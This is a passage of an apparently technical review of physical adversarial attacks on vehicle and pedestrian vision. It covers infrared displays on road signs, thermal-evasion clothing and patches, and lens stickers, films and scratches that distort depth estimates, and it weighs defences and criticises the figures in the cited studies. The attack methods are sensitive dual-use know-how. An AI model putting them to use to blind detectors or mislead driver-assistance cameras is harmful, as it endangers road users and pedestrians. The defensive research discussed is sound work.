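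The team tested ten classifiers and two object detectors. They filmed each set-up for 30 seconds and measured the share of frames with an error. The table gives some of the results for a 30-centimetre display showing a full circle, filmed indoors.

| Sign and model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
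| Stop, YOLO11 (detector) | 0% | 43.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 56.0% |
| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | 4.1% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |

With the LEDs off, the two classifiers in the table read every sign correctly. When the LEDs were on, many models read the signs correctly again at 5 metres, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a correct reading that late may be of little use.

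The most common wrong label was "no vehicles", which in Germany is a white disc with a red border. The display puts a bright disc over the sign, so the classifiers may have labelled it "no vehicles" because that is what it looked like in the camera image. This would explain why such a crude shape worked on so many models and why the attacker had little control over the label.

Darkness mostly helped the attack. In a test lit by car headlamps, the circle caused errors on the 30 km/h sign at 5 metres in 88 to 100 percent of frames, up from about 4 percent. However, the two wedges almost stopped working against ConvNeXt on the stop sign at 15 and 20 metres. The researchers attribute this to exposures that were too short for a full turn. Such short exposures are surprising at night, but the camera may have shortened them in response to light reflected from the sign.

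They also attached a 15-centimetre portable version to a speed limit sign in an indoor car park and drove towards it from 30 metres away at up to 10 km/h. In five runs with seven classifiers, the share of misread frames ranged from 23 to 98 percent. They did not test a complete driving system.

In a version with visible LEDs, blue, cyan and magenta circles on a stop sign caused errors in every frame at every distance, while red, green and yellow ones often failed. Cameras record the infrared display's light as magenta, one of the effective colours, so its advantage over visible LEDs is that people can't see the light. They could still notice the motor and blades on the sign.

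### Filters and what they cost at night

Kühr and colleagues tested the same type of sensor with and without an infrared-cut filter. Without the filter, two classifiers misread the sign in every frame. The filter removed the display from the picture, and both classifiers then read the sign correctly in every frame, with an average confidence of about 93 percent. A filter should work equally well against the lasers, lamps and films, whatever pattern the attacker uses and whatever vision model the car runs.

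A near-infrared filter would also block light that the camera uses at night. Zimmer and colleagues write that this would significantly impair the camera, but neither they nor Kühr and colleagues measure how many pedestrians or lane markings a filtered camera would miss. The loss probably depends on the car's headlamps, because halogen lamps emit a lot of near-infrared light and white LEDs emit very little. Without such measurements, it is hard to judge whether leaving out the filter is worth the risk.

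A filter that moves aside after dark would give no protection when these attacks work best. A car with several cameras could instead use a filtered one to read signs and an unfiltered one to look for people and obstacles. Signs are designed to reflect headlights, so the filtered camera might read them almost as well. None of these teams tested that arrangement. Zimmer and colleagues tried covering the sign with infrared-absorbing film, but the film made the sign considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

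### Detecting infrared light in software

PatchCleanser, the masking defence mentioned earlier, tries many combinations of masks. If the classifier gives the same label every time, the defence certifies that label as safe. The method relies on a partly covered object still being recognisable, which is true of a dog but often not of a speed-limit sign.

Sato and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on simulated laser spots. It certified a wrong label in 13 percent of clean cases and 54 percent of attacked ones, and the paper's figure of 33.5 percent is the average of the two. That test used masks slightly smaller than the spots. Larger masks, which could cover a spot completely, raised the rates to 29 and 71 percent and cut accuracy on clean signs from 95 to 66 percent. A false certificate is worse than an ordinary error because it marks the wrong label as reliable.

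The same team built a detector for the laser's speckle. It looks for areas with the false colours that infrared light produces on a particular camera, then checks whether the brightness there varies sharply from pixel to pixel. By day it detected 96 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of clean signs. At night it detected 92 percent and wrongly flagged 6.7 percent. The paper's introduction pairs the daytime detection rate with the night-time false-alarm rate, although the two come from different sets of images. Each set had only 75 clean and 75 attacked images, so there were just five false alarms at night. LEDs and torches don't produce strong speckle, so the detector would probably miss the film and the rotating display.

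General defences helped only partly against the film attack. Adversarial training and two kinds of image smoothing reduced its digital success rate from 95 percent to between 62 and 68 percent. Zimmer and colleagues therefore designed a detector that uses a segmentation model to divide the image of a sign into regions, then counts them. The projected squares create many more regions than the few in an ordinary sign, so the detector rejects any sign with more than a set number.

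With a stationary camera, the detector missed only 2 percent of attacks, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99 percent. From a moving car, it missed 25 percent and its F1 score fell to 85 percent, probably because distant signs are too small to divide reliably. The best limit was 22 regions for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving car. The team chose both limits using the same images on which it measured the results, so the results overstate the detector's performance. A real system would also need a rule for changing the limit with distance. An attacker could also use fewer squares. In digital tests, 32 squares instead of 192 still caused some wrong label on about 90 percent of German signs.

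Kühr and colleagues' detector looks for the magenta colour that infrared light can appear to have on camera. Around an area where all three channels are saturated, it checks whether very high red and blue values outnumber very high green ones. On more than 180,000 frames, it found 55 to 99 percent of the displays, depending on the set-up, and raised two false alarms on about 27,000 clean frames. The clean frames came from the same few test scenes, so they are weak evidence of how the detector would react to pink shop lights or purple advertising. It would also need adjusting for each type of sensor.

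The defence in *I Can See the Light* is meant to detect false traffic lights. According to Sato and colleagues, the software looks for a lamp's reflection on the road, since a real light produces one and an infrared lamp aimed at the camera doesn't. It also compares the colours of the reflections. The defence can't protect road signs because they don't emit light.

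## Attacks on thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat radiation that objects give off, so it can find a pedestrian in complete darkness. It doesn't respond to the visible and near-infrared light used in the attacks described so far, so an attacker has to change how warm something looks. Researchers have done this with small bulbs, insulating patches and cold packs, mostly to hide people from pedestrian detectors.

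### What the camera measures

Every object emits infrared radiation, and warmer objects emit more. At everyday temperatures, the wavelengths are mostly around 10 micrometres, more than ten times as long as near-infrared light. The amount also depends on emissivity (ε), the share of radiation that a surface emits compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. An opaque surface reflects the remaining share, 1 − ε, from its surroundings. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the total radiation leaving each square metre is

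$$M=\varepsilon\sigma T^4+(1-\varepsilon)\sigma T_{\text{sur}}^4$$

where *T* is the temperature of the surface and *T*<sub>sur</sub> that of the surroundings, both in kelvins, and σ is a constant. If the camera treats every surface as a perfect emitter, it displays the temperature

$$T_{\text{app}}=\bigl[\varepsilon T^4+(1-\varepsilon)T_{\text{sur}}^4\bigr]^{1/4}$$

This is an approximation, because real cameras record only part of the spectrum.

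To a thermal camera, a surface at 305 K (32 °C) in a room at 293 K (20 °C) appears at its true temperature if its emissivity is 1. If its emissivity is 0.5, it appears to be at 299.2 K, about 6 °C cooler. An attacker can therefore change how warm a surface appears by altering either its temperature or its emissivity. Changing the emissivity works only if the surface and its surroundings differ in temperature. If both are at 293 K, the emitted and reflected radiation add up to the same total for any emissivity, so a pattern made by varying the emissivity disappears.

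### Why the patterns are coarse

Printed colours have little effect on a thermal camera. Most inks and fabrics have similar, high emissivities whatever their colour, and a thin layer of ink takes on the temperature of the cloth beneath it. Colour matters somewhat more in sunlight, because dark colours absorb more of it and warm up. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some earlier attacks used such differences in absorption.

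Fine detail is also hard to produce. Heat spreads sideways through a material and blurs sharp edges, and thermal images have few pixels and only one channel. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Thermal Topology Collapse* that a usable pattern has to consist of large, smooth areas. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, the first physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector. They began by computing a pattern pixel by pixel. It worked well in simulation, but it looked like noise and they had no practical way to make it.

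### Bulbs, insulation and cold packs

Zhu and colleagues turned to small bulbs on a piece of cardboard. On a thermal camera, each bulb is a round spot that fades smoothly from the centre, so the team could describe the whole board as

$$P(x,y)=\mu+\sum_{i=1}^{n}s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2+(y-y_i)^2}{2\sigma_b^2}\right)$$

Here μ is the background, and the height *s* and width σ<sub>b</sub> of a spot come from measurements of a real bulb. The program could change only the centres (*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>), so with 22 bulbs it adjusted 44 numbers, compared with 90,000 pixels in the original patch.

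The team measured the effect by average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 percent that reflects both how many people a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Volunteers walked the same route three times, once with the lit board, once with a blank board and once with nothing, at distances of 3 to 15 metres. The lit board lowered the AP of the detector YOLOv3 by 34.5 percent, and the blank board lowered it by 14.9 percent. More than two fifths of the effect may therefore have come from holding any board in front of the body. The attack worked only when the board faced within about 45 degrees of the camera.

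Clothing can work from more directions. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, used aerogel, a very good insulator that keeps body heat from reaching the surface above it, so the surface stays close to air temperature and looks dark. The program divided a piece of cloth into a 20-by-20 grid and chose which squares to insulate. It repeated the grid across the cloth and tested random, distorted sections, because a camera records only part of a garment and the fabric folds.

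Five volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres from the camera. The computed pattern lowered YOLOv3's AP by 64.6 percent, a random pattern by 28.3 percent and completely insulated clothing by 22.8 percent. Hiding most of the body's heat was much less effective than breaking it up into the right pattern, which may be because the detector can still recognise a fully insulated person by their warm head and human outline. The clothing worked best from the front and back and worst from the side, and its success rate fell quickly beyond 7 metres.

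The same group also made clothing with carbon heaters, which create a pattern of warm areas instead of cool ones. Hu and colleagues point out that such heat sources need a power supply and careful control.

Warming and cooling pastes need no power. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *HOTCOLD Block*, tested a warming paste that averaged 53 °C for six hours and a cooling paste that stayed at about 24 °C for four. Both still showed on a thermal camera under another garment. Each patch is a plain block, so the program could vary only its size, shape and position. It built each shape from a three-by-three grid of squares and searched with particle swarm optimisation, the method used in the shadow attack.

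In simulation, four patches in a computed layout lowered the AP of the detector YOLOv5 from 94.8 to 43.0 percent and hid 40.4 percent of the people it had previously found. Randomly placed patches that didn't overlap hid 23.9 percent. With seven larger patches, the computed layout hid 89.9 percent and random placement hid 88.4 percent, so the layout hardly matters once the patches cover enough of the body. In physical tests, the patches succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at one and two metres, but only about 34 percent of the time further away. Those tests used just 112 images, all taken within four metres by a camera with a resolution of 160 by 120 pixels. The patches also disappear from view when the wearer turns.

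Later work gave the patches more elaborate shapes. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) reports 93.6 percent success for one pedestrian when the program optimised both shape and position, and 54 to 60 percent when it optimised only one. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) optimises the position, angle, length and shade of simple blocks without access to the detector's weights. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) reports 96.2 percent success in physical tests with ellipses, and about 61 percent with lines and triangles.

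*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) criticises the inconsistent measures of success in this field and proposes standard ones. For example, confidence thresholds vary between studies. The 2022 aerogel tests used 0.7, so a person detected with a confidence of 0.65 counted as hidden. Hu and colleagues used 0.5, which is a harder test for the attacker.

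### One cold pattern for many people

Hu and colleagues' method, the Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA), computes one pattern of cold patches for everyone in a dataset instead of a new pattern for each person or pose. It starts with a grid of 36 blocks, each of which the program can switch on or off. It can also bend the edges of the blocks into curves:

$$B(t)=(1-t)^2P_0+2t(1-t)P_1+t^2P_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

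The corners *P*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are fixed. The point *P*<sub>1</sub> starts halfway between them and can move at right angles to the edge, which bends the curve. The program limits this movement to 0.45 of the grid spacing because neighbouring edges could touch at 0.5.

Particle swarm optimisation, a black-box search method, then improves 50 candidate patterns over ten rounds. In each round, the program places every candidate on all the pedestrians in the dataset, adds random distortions to simulate folds, movement and noise, and averages the detector's confidence.

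The digital tests covered nine detectors and five datasets. The average success rate over the nine detectors ranged from 52.6 to 77.9 percent, depending on the dataset. For each combination of detector and dataset, however, the program computed a separate pattern. On one dataset, it hid 89.9 percent of people from the detector Faster R-CNN but only 20.2 percent from DETR, which uses a transformer to combine information from across the image. When the team moved a YOLOv3 pattern from that dataset to the other four, it succeeded in 34 to 77 percent of cases, or 49 percent on average. (The paper's average of 51.75 percent includes the original dataset.)

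Hu and colleagues call UPPA the first universal physical attack on infrared pedestrian detectors, but this is doubtful. The programs for the bulb board and the aerogel clothing had already averaged over many pedestrians, and several volunteers used the same board or clothing. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) classifies HOTCOLD Block as universal too.

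For the physical test, the team put cold patches inside a raincoat and took 232 images at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres. The reported overall success rate of 92.59 percent applies only to YOLOv3. Success was 100 percent up to 6 metres and fell to 85.3 percent at 8.4 metres. The rates at each distance, weighted by the number of images, average about 95 percent, which doesn't quite match the reported 92.59 percent.

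In the main digital test, the success rate against YOLOv3 was only 62.4 percent. Real patches would normally be less effective than simulated ones, so the physical test was probably easier, perhaps because the person was close and unobstructed. The team reports no physical test of randomly placed patches, which could also have hidden some people.

The patches stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours, but their contrast depends on the temperature around them. On a cold night, the outside of a coat may be cooler than 24 °C, so a "cold" patch could blend in or even look warm. The team reports results by distance but not by air temperature.

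### Clothing designed on a 3D model

In August 2026, Zhu, Huang and colleagues presented a simpler version of the aerogel clothing in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*. They built 3D models of a person and a coat and covered them with real thermal photographs taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors. This let the program test a design from every direction before anyone made it.

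The design consists of 36 aerogel squares, each six centimetres across, on the inside of an ordinary coat. The program adjusts 108 numbers, which set the position and angle of every square. Adding more squares didn't help. In simulation, 36 squares hid the wearer from the detector YOLOv9 in 86.4 percent of cases, and 60 squares did so in 83.7 percent. This fits the earlier finding that complete insulation works poorly.

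Volunteers wearing the coat turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres, and the team collected 2,000 images for each kind of clothing. YOLOv9 missed the volunteers in 80.1 percent of images indoors and 76.9 percent outdoors. It missed them in 26.5 and 23.0 percent respectively when the squares were placed randomly, and in 7.1 and 8.4 percent when they wore ordinary clothing. This is stronger evidence than the UPPA test because it uses more images and the comparison with random placement shows how much the design contributed.

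At 5 metres, the success rate stayed above 77 percent from every direction, though it was lower from the side. For a wearer facing the camera, it was above 78 percent from 3 to 8 metres and then dropped quickly, as the squares became too small in the image. The team also varied the conditions:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sunny, cloudy, foggy | 78.1%, 75.8%, 74.6% |
| City road, hillside, riverside | 76.3%, 77.2%, 75.1% |
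| Start of wear, after five hours | 83.2%, 77.8% |
| Standing, arms hanging or crossed | 81.1%, 60.8% |
| Sitting, arms hanging or crossed | 77.5%, 56.2% |

When the wearer crosses their arms, warm sleeves cover part of the pattern. A more basic limit is that the attack depends on the air being cooler than the wearer. Above about 30 °C, the aerogel squares approach body temperature and the pattern fades.

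The coat also worked less well on detectors it wasn't designed for. In simulation, the design made for YOLOv9 succeeded against nine other detectors in 26 to 58 percent of cases. A design made for three detectors together succeeded in 70 to 81 percent. A physical coat with the second design hid people from YOLOv11 in 62.6 percent of cases, compared with 41.9 percent for the first design.

### Fooling visible and thermal cameras together

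A system with both thermal and ordinary cameras can compare their images, and a thermal pattern alone may leave the person clearly visible in the ordinary image. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) addresses this by optimising a patch's outline, which both cameras can record. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) computes two patterns separately, then fixes a cold patch behind a printed poster.

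Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, point out that flat patches work only from a narrow range of angles. An earlier kind of clothing covered a printed pattern with a heat-reflecting film, but the film blocked 30 percent of the visible light. Their clothing uses both materials without overlapping them. Each 2.5-centimetre square is either printed fabric, whose colour the program can choose, or aluminium film, whose low emissivity makes it look cool to a thermal camera.

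Colour and material are difficult to optimise together because choosing film fixes a square's colour. At each step, the program therefore adjusts only the colour of a random 70 percent of the squares and only the material of the rest. This procedure raised digital success rates from between 46 and 88 percent, depending on the detector, to at least 98.8 percent.

For the physical test, five volunteers wore the clothing indoors and outdoors, at 2 to 15 metres and from all directions. The team collected 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images, covering every type of clothing and patch it compared. It tested detectors that combine the two images at an early, middle or late stage of processing, and a separate detector for each camera. The unified patch in the table comes from *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), an extended version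 of the outline method.

| Detector | Ordinary clothing | Unified patch | Fabric and film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early combination | 15.2% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Middle combination | 19.6% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late combination | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Visible image only | 9.4% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Thermal image only | 11.6% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The last two rows matter for a cautious system that reacts when either detector finds a person, because the clothing must defeat both detectors at once to fool it. This would happen in about 39 percent of image pairs if the misses were independent, but the two rates alone are consistent with any share from 26 to 61 percent. Two separate detectors may therefore offer more protection than one that combines the images.

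Huang and colleagues also use emissivity, but to hide vehicles. Their program designs patches by arranging materials in a dartboard pattern, choosing from a library that includes aluminium (emissivity 0.15) and ceramics (0.90). In simulation, the patches made detectors miss or mislabel vehicles in 64 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the detector and dataset.

The simulation counts only emitted radiation, which makes the ceramic six times as bright as the aluminium at the same temperature. Under the conditions of the earlier example, adding reflected radiation reduces the difference to 13 percent, or about 9 °C in apparent temperature. A thermal camera could easily record that, but the contrast would change with the surroundings, which weakens the paper's claim that the pattern stays stable as the air temperature changes. The team ran no physical test.

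### Retraining and image restoration

Retraining the detector on attacked images has weakened attacks to very different degrees. Wei and colleagues added images with hot and cold patches to the training data, and YOLOv5's AP under attack rose from 43.0 to 91.6 percent with no loss on ordinary images. Hu and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on five attacked images for every clean one, which lowered UPPA's success rate from 86.2 to 28.2 percent. They then computed a new pattern against the retrained detector, as a real attacker might, and the rate rose only to 36.9 percent.

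Retraining lowered the success rate of the 3D-designed coat only from 86.4 to 75.1 percent. It may have worked less well than against UPPA largely because only one training image in ten showed the attack. Zhu and colleagues kept the share low because a larger one reduced average precision (AP) on ordinary images by more than 10 percent. Hu and colleagues give no figure for ordinary images after retraining, so the stronger protection against UPPA may have come with a similar drop in AP.

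A defender may not need to know the attacker's pattern. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* describes POD, a detector that is trained on random simulated patches and detects both people and patches. Its AP was 98.1 percent on clean images and 91.3 percent against patches with optimised shapes and positions. But when Zhu and colleagues trained YOLOv9 on random dark patches, the coat's success rate fell by only 9.2 percentage points. POD may have done better because of its design, because of its training mix, or because it faced an easier attack than the coat, which spreads 36 patches over the whole body.

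Image restoration has been less effective. Inpainting left UPPA with a success rate of 66.1 percent. The cold areas are large, so the software has to reconstruct much of the person from little evidence. Smoothing the image and reducing the number of grey levels mainly remove fine detail, and they lowered the coat's success rate by less than seven percentage points. Eight defences, including retraining and three methods designed for patches, all left the clothing that fools both kinds of camera with a success rate of at least 70 percent.

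## Stickers, films and scratches on the lens

An attacker who can touch a camera once can alter its lens or protective cover and affect the pictures it takes from then on. Researchers have tried printed dots, coloured film, an extra lens and scratches. These alterations need no power or aiming, and the attacker can be far away when they take effect.

### Why a small dot becomes a large blur

Light from each distant point fills the whole aperture, the opening of the lens, so a small opaque dot on the front glass blocks only part of it. The point still appears in the picture, but dimmer. Neighbouring points lose light to the same dot, which therefore shows up as a soft, translucent blob. If the lens has focal length *f* and aperture width *A*, and a dot of width *s* sits a distance *d* in front of it, the blob's width on the sensor is roughly

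$$w\approx f\,\frac{A+s}{d}$$

Suppose *f* is 8.5 millimetres, *A* is 3 millimetres and *d* is 13 millimetres. A 1-millimetre dot blocks up to 11 percent of the light and leaves a blob 2.6 millimetres wide. A 0.1-millimetre dot blocks only 0.1 percent, but its blob is still 2 millimetres wide. *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) reports the same effect in photographs, where shrinking a dot below a certain size made its blob fainter but not smaller. Pixels are only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, so the lens blurs any mark over hundreds of them, which makes fine patterns like those in digital attacks impossible.

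A mark also scatters some light towards the sensor. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, attribute the artefacts of lens dirt to the same combination of lost and scattered light. Li and colleagues approximated the result with a blending formula:

$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\gamma,\qquad \alpha=\alpha_{\max}\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{\rho^2}{r^2}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

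Here *x* is the pixel's original value, γ is the dot's colour as the camera records it, and α is the dot's opacity at that pixel. The opacity falls with the distance ρ from the dot's centre, *r* sets the dot's size, and β sets the sharpness of its edge. With α at 0.3 and γ at 100, a white letter with a value of 200 becomes 170, and a dark border with a value of 20 becomes 44. The difference between them shrinks from 180 to 126, whatever the dot's colour.

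A mark on the lens produces a blob that stays in the same part of the frame and affects whatever appears there. One mark can therefore disturb thousands of scenes, but the attacker can't adapt it to any of them.

### The adversarial camera sticker

Li and colleagues wanted a sticker that would make a classifier give every object of a certain class the same chosen wrong label. To measure how a printed dot changes a picture, they first photographed a scene with and without the dot, using a fixed camera. They then adjusted a blending formula until its prediction matched the real photograph as closely as possible. After doing this for 50 dots, they fixed the size, opacity and softness of all dots and kept the ten colours that most often caused errors.

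With everything else about the dots fixed, a program chose their positions and colours. For each dot in turn, it tried all ten colours at each of 2,025 positions and kept the combination that most favoured the target label over the true one. It then fine-tuned the positions with gradients from the classifier, ResNet-50, so this is a white-box attack.

In digital tests, ten dots made the classifier label keyboards as "mouse" in 49.6 percent of images, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Six dots, the number on the real stickers, did so in 36 percent. Over 50 random pairs of classes, six dots produced the chosen label in 31 percent of images and reduced correct labels from 74 to 42 percent.

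For the physical test, the team filmed objects through printed stickers from several angles and distances, recording 1,000 frames for each sticker.

| Object | Chosen label | Frames with the chosen label | Frames still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Street sign | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% |
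| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% |

On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in about 52 percent of frames and the correct one in 27 percent. Later papers quote a success rate of 73.26 percent, which matches the share of frames that didn't get the correct label. The sticker may not have caused all of those errors, because the classifier misread 15 percent of the keyboards and 36 percent of the street signs in the digital test even without any dots. The team gives no error rates for the filmed objects without a sticker. The 52 percent figure is better evidence of the sticker's effect, because the classifier almost never confuses a clean street sign with a guitar pick. "Space bar" was an easier target, since a space bar is part of a keyboard.

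### The translucent patch

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, extended the idea to object detectors. Their patch is meant to hide every stop sign while leaving cars, people and other objects detectable, so that the camera seems to work normally. It consists of eight blurred ovals on transparent paper. A program adjusts the position, size, slant and colour of each oval to minimise

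$$\ell=0.74\,\ell_{\text{target}}+0.15\,\ell_{\text{IoU}}+0.10\,\ell_{\text{others}}+0.01\,\ell_{\text{print}}$$

The first term is the detector's confidence in the stop sign. The second measures how well the predicted box overlaps the real sign, so reducing it pushes the box out of place. The third is the average change in confidence for all other classes, which penalises a patch that hides them too. The last penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

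To test the printed patch, the team put it on a webcam lens and filmed driving videos playing on a computer screen. With the patch on, the detector YOLOv5 missed 42.27 percent of the stop signs it had found without it, but also 21.54 percent of other objects. A patch with random ovals hid 20.57 percent of the stop signs and 19.27 percent of other objects, so about half of the effect on stop signs could have come from having any such patch on the lens. In most scenes, the detector eventually found the stop sign, but very late.

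In the digital test, average precision fell by 42.47 percentage points, from 95.17 to 52.7 percent. This is a different measure from the other result, though the numbers are almost the same. Patches computed for YOLOv5 also lowered the average precision of two other detectors, by 24 and 40 percentage points.

Zolfi and colleagues also put plain coloured films over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. A red film hid a stop sign, and a cyan film made the car display a red traffic light as green. In the webcam test, plain films hid nearly every stop sign but also about 82 percent of all other objects, so the effect was close to that of covering the lens.

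### Single films, strips and an extra lens

Several dots are hard to place accurately, so later attacks used a single piece of film. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Color Film*, covered the whole view with one colour and searched for the most effective shade and density. The attack caused a wrong label on 95.9 percent of 1,000 digital images. With real film, it succeeded on 21 of 26 indoor photographs and 91 of 105 outdoor ones. The digital success rate rose from 15.8 percent at a density of 0.1 to 92.4 percent at 0.7, where little of the scene's contrast would remain.

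Hu and Shi report that a network retrained on tinted images classified more than 95 percent of them correctly. The original network was right on only about 86 percent of untinted images, so the team may have tested the retrained network on images from its training set.

In *Adversarial Camera Patch*, Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues (2023) used one translucent strip, chosen by a search that needed only the detector's outputs. Indoors, YOLOv5 missed or mislabelled 78 percent of the signs in one set of videos and 96 percent in another. For real signs outdoors, the paper gives the rate as both 83.31 and 88.31 percent. The lower figure seems more likely, because the paper's rates for 27 combinations of distance and angle average 84 percent. The strip's colour made little difference. The paper reports no test with a randomly placed strip, so it's unclear how much the search contributed. *AdvRain*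 (2023) imitates raindrops, which people might mistake for real rain. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes printing such drops on a translucent sticker.

An extra lens changes the apparent size of objects instead of their colour. Software that estimates depth from one picture relies partly on apparent size, so objects seem further away when a concave lens shrinks them. A concave lens with a focal length of 20 centimetres, mounted 5 centimetres in front of the camera, makes a car 10 metres away look as small as one at about 12.5 metres. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on a prototype vehicle and a phone. The estimated depth differed from the depth they had calculated by an average of 11.48 percent with concave lenses and 29.84 percent with convex ones.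 These percentages show how imprecise the attack was, not how far the depth shifted. The team acknowledges that the attachment was easy to see.

### SLASH: a scratch that spreads light into a streak

Dots and films alter every picture, and anyone who finds one will know that somebody put it there. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (June 2026) describes SLASH, an attack using one or two small scratches that look like ordinary wear. The scratches have almost no effect until a bright, compact light such as a headlamp comes into view.

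A scratch scatters only a little of the light that passes through it, too little to notice unless the source is far brighter than its surroundings. Because the scratch is far out of focus, the scattered light forms a long streak instead of a sharp line.

The team's model predicts the streak from the geometry. It projects the scratch onto the image as a straight line and centres the streak on the point of that line nearest the lamp. The streak runs along the line and fades as the lamp moves away from it. Its length is the width of the blur from a single point on the scratch:

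$$c=A\,\frac{|z_f-z_s|}{z_s}$$

Here *z*<sub>f</sub> is the distance from the lens to the sensor, and *z*<sub>s</sub> is the distance at which the lens would bring the scratch into focus. For the team's camera, which has the dimensions used in the dot example, *c* is about 2 millimetres. The simpler formula also gives about 2 millimetres for a very small mark.

Depth networks rely on outlines, shading and the place where an object meets the ground. A streak across a car disturbs these cues, and it moves with the car from frame to frame because the car's headlamps cause it. An angle and an offset define each scratch, so a program only has to choose four numbers for a pair of scratches. It tries 100 pairs on a copy of the network and keeps the one that most shifts the car's estimated distance in the desired direction.

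The digital tests used 892 frames from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings. The table shows how far the scratches shifted the estimated distance at night, as a share of the true distance. The first three models estimate depth for the whole image, and the other three detect objects and locate them in three dimensions.

| Model | Random scratches | Designed to bring the car closer | Designed to push it away |
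|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |
| FCOS3D | +1.3% | −1.7% | +6.5% |
| PGD | +0.8% | −1.9% | +6.2% |
| OVM3D | −0.4% | −7.5% | +8.5% |

A car 20 metres away can appear up to about 6.5 metres closer or 7 metres further away. The object detectors' distance estimates were much harder to shift, perhaps because the detectors have learned the usual sizes of vehicles. By day, when the light comes from reflections on the bodywork, the detectors missed 6 to 8 percent of the cars.

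The program designed each of these pairs for the same short sequence the team tested it on, but a real attacker has to make the scratch before the camera meets its target. On new scenes with cars at similar distances and angles, the depth shifts kept between 24 and 92 percent of their size, with an average of 61 percent. Scratches made 5 degrees off the intended angle kept at least 76 percent of their effect, so the scratching doesn't have to be very precise.

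### Physical tests of SLASH

The team mounted two cameras one above the other behind identical covers and scratched only one cover, using patterns designed on the nuScenes dataset. They had no measured distances, so they compared the distance estimates from the camera behind the scratched cover with those from the other camera. Acrylic and glass covers gave similar results.

For a parked car, the estimate shifted by up to 10.7 percent in daylight and 16.9 percent at night, but only at certain angles to the light. When the headlamps pointed straight at the cameras, the scratched camera lost the car in every frame, while the clean one lost it in 6.1 percent of frames.

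When the car drove towards the cameras, the attack worked best between 30 and 15 metres. In the strongest daytime case, the estimated distance rose from about 20 to 26 metres, although the paper elsewhere gives the daytime shift as 4.7 metres. At night the shift was about 7 metres. With the car's lights off, the same scratched cover changed the average estimate by only +0.1 percent for md4all and −1.6 percent for OVM3D. This is strong evidence that the streak caused the errors, and it also means a test drive without bright lights could miss the damage.

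In a test on a single scene, a commercial stereo camera's second lens did not prevent a depth error. With a scratched cover over one lens, the camera reported a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away.

The team did not test cameras behind a windscreen, where many driver-assistance cameras sit. The formula predicts that a scratch 50 millimetres from the lens would leave a streak about a quarter as long as one at 13 millimetres. Other lights can also spoil the attack if their streaks cover the target. The tests did not include a system that plans or brakes, so they don't show how a car would respond to the wrong distance.

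### Getting at the lens

All these attacks require someone to reach the lens, unlike those that use a projector or laser. Zhou et al. and the SLASH team imagine a car left in a public car park or at a garage. This is plausible for exterior cameras, but a camera inside the cabin is harder to reach. Someone with that much access could also damage the car in simpler ways, but a scratch looks accidental and can take effect weeks later.

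Zolfi and colleagues suggest attacking through the supply chain instead. A dishonest supplier could mark many lenses before assembly, and a universal pattern suits this attack because it doesn't depend on the scene. But a manufacturer that photographs a plain white surface with each finished camera would probably notice dots or a tint. A scratch could pass that test unless the inspector also shone a lamp at the lens.

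### Inspecting, cleaning and repairing

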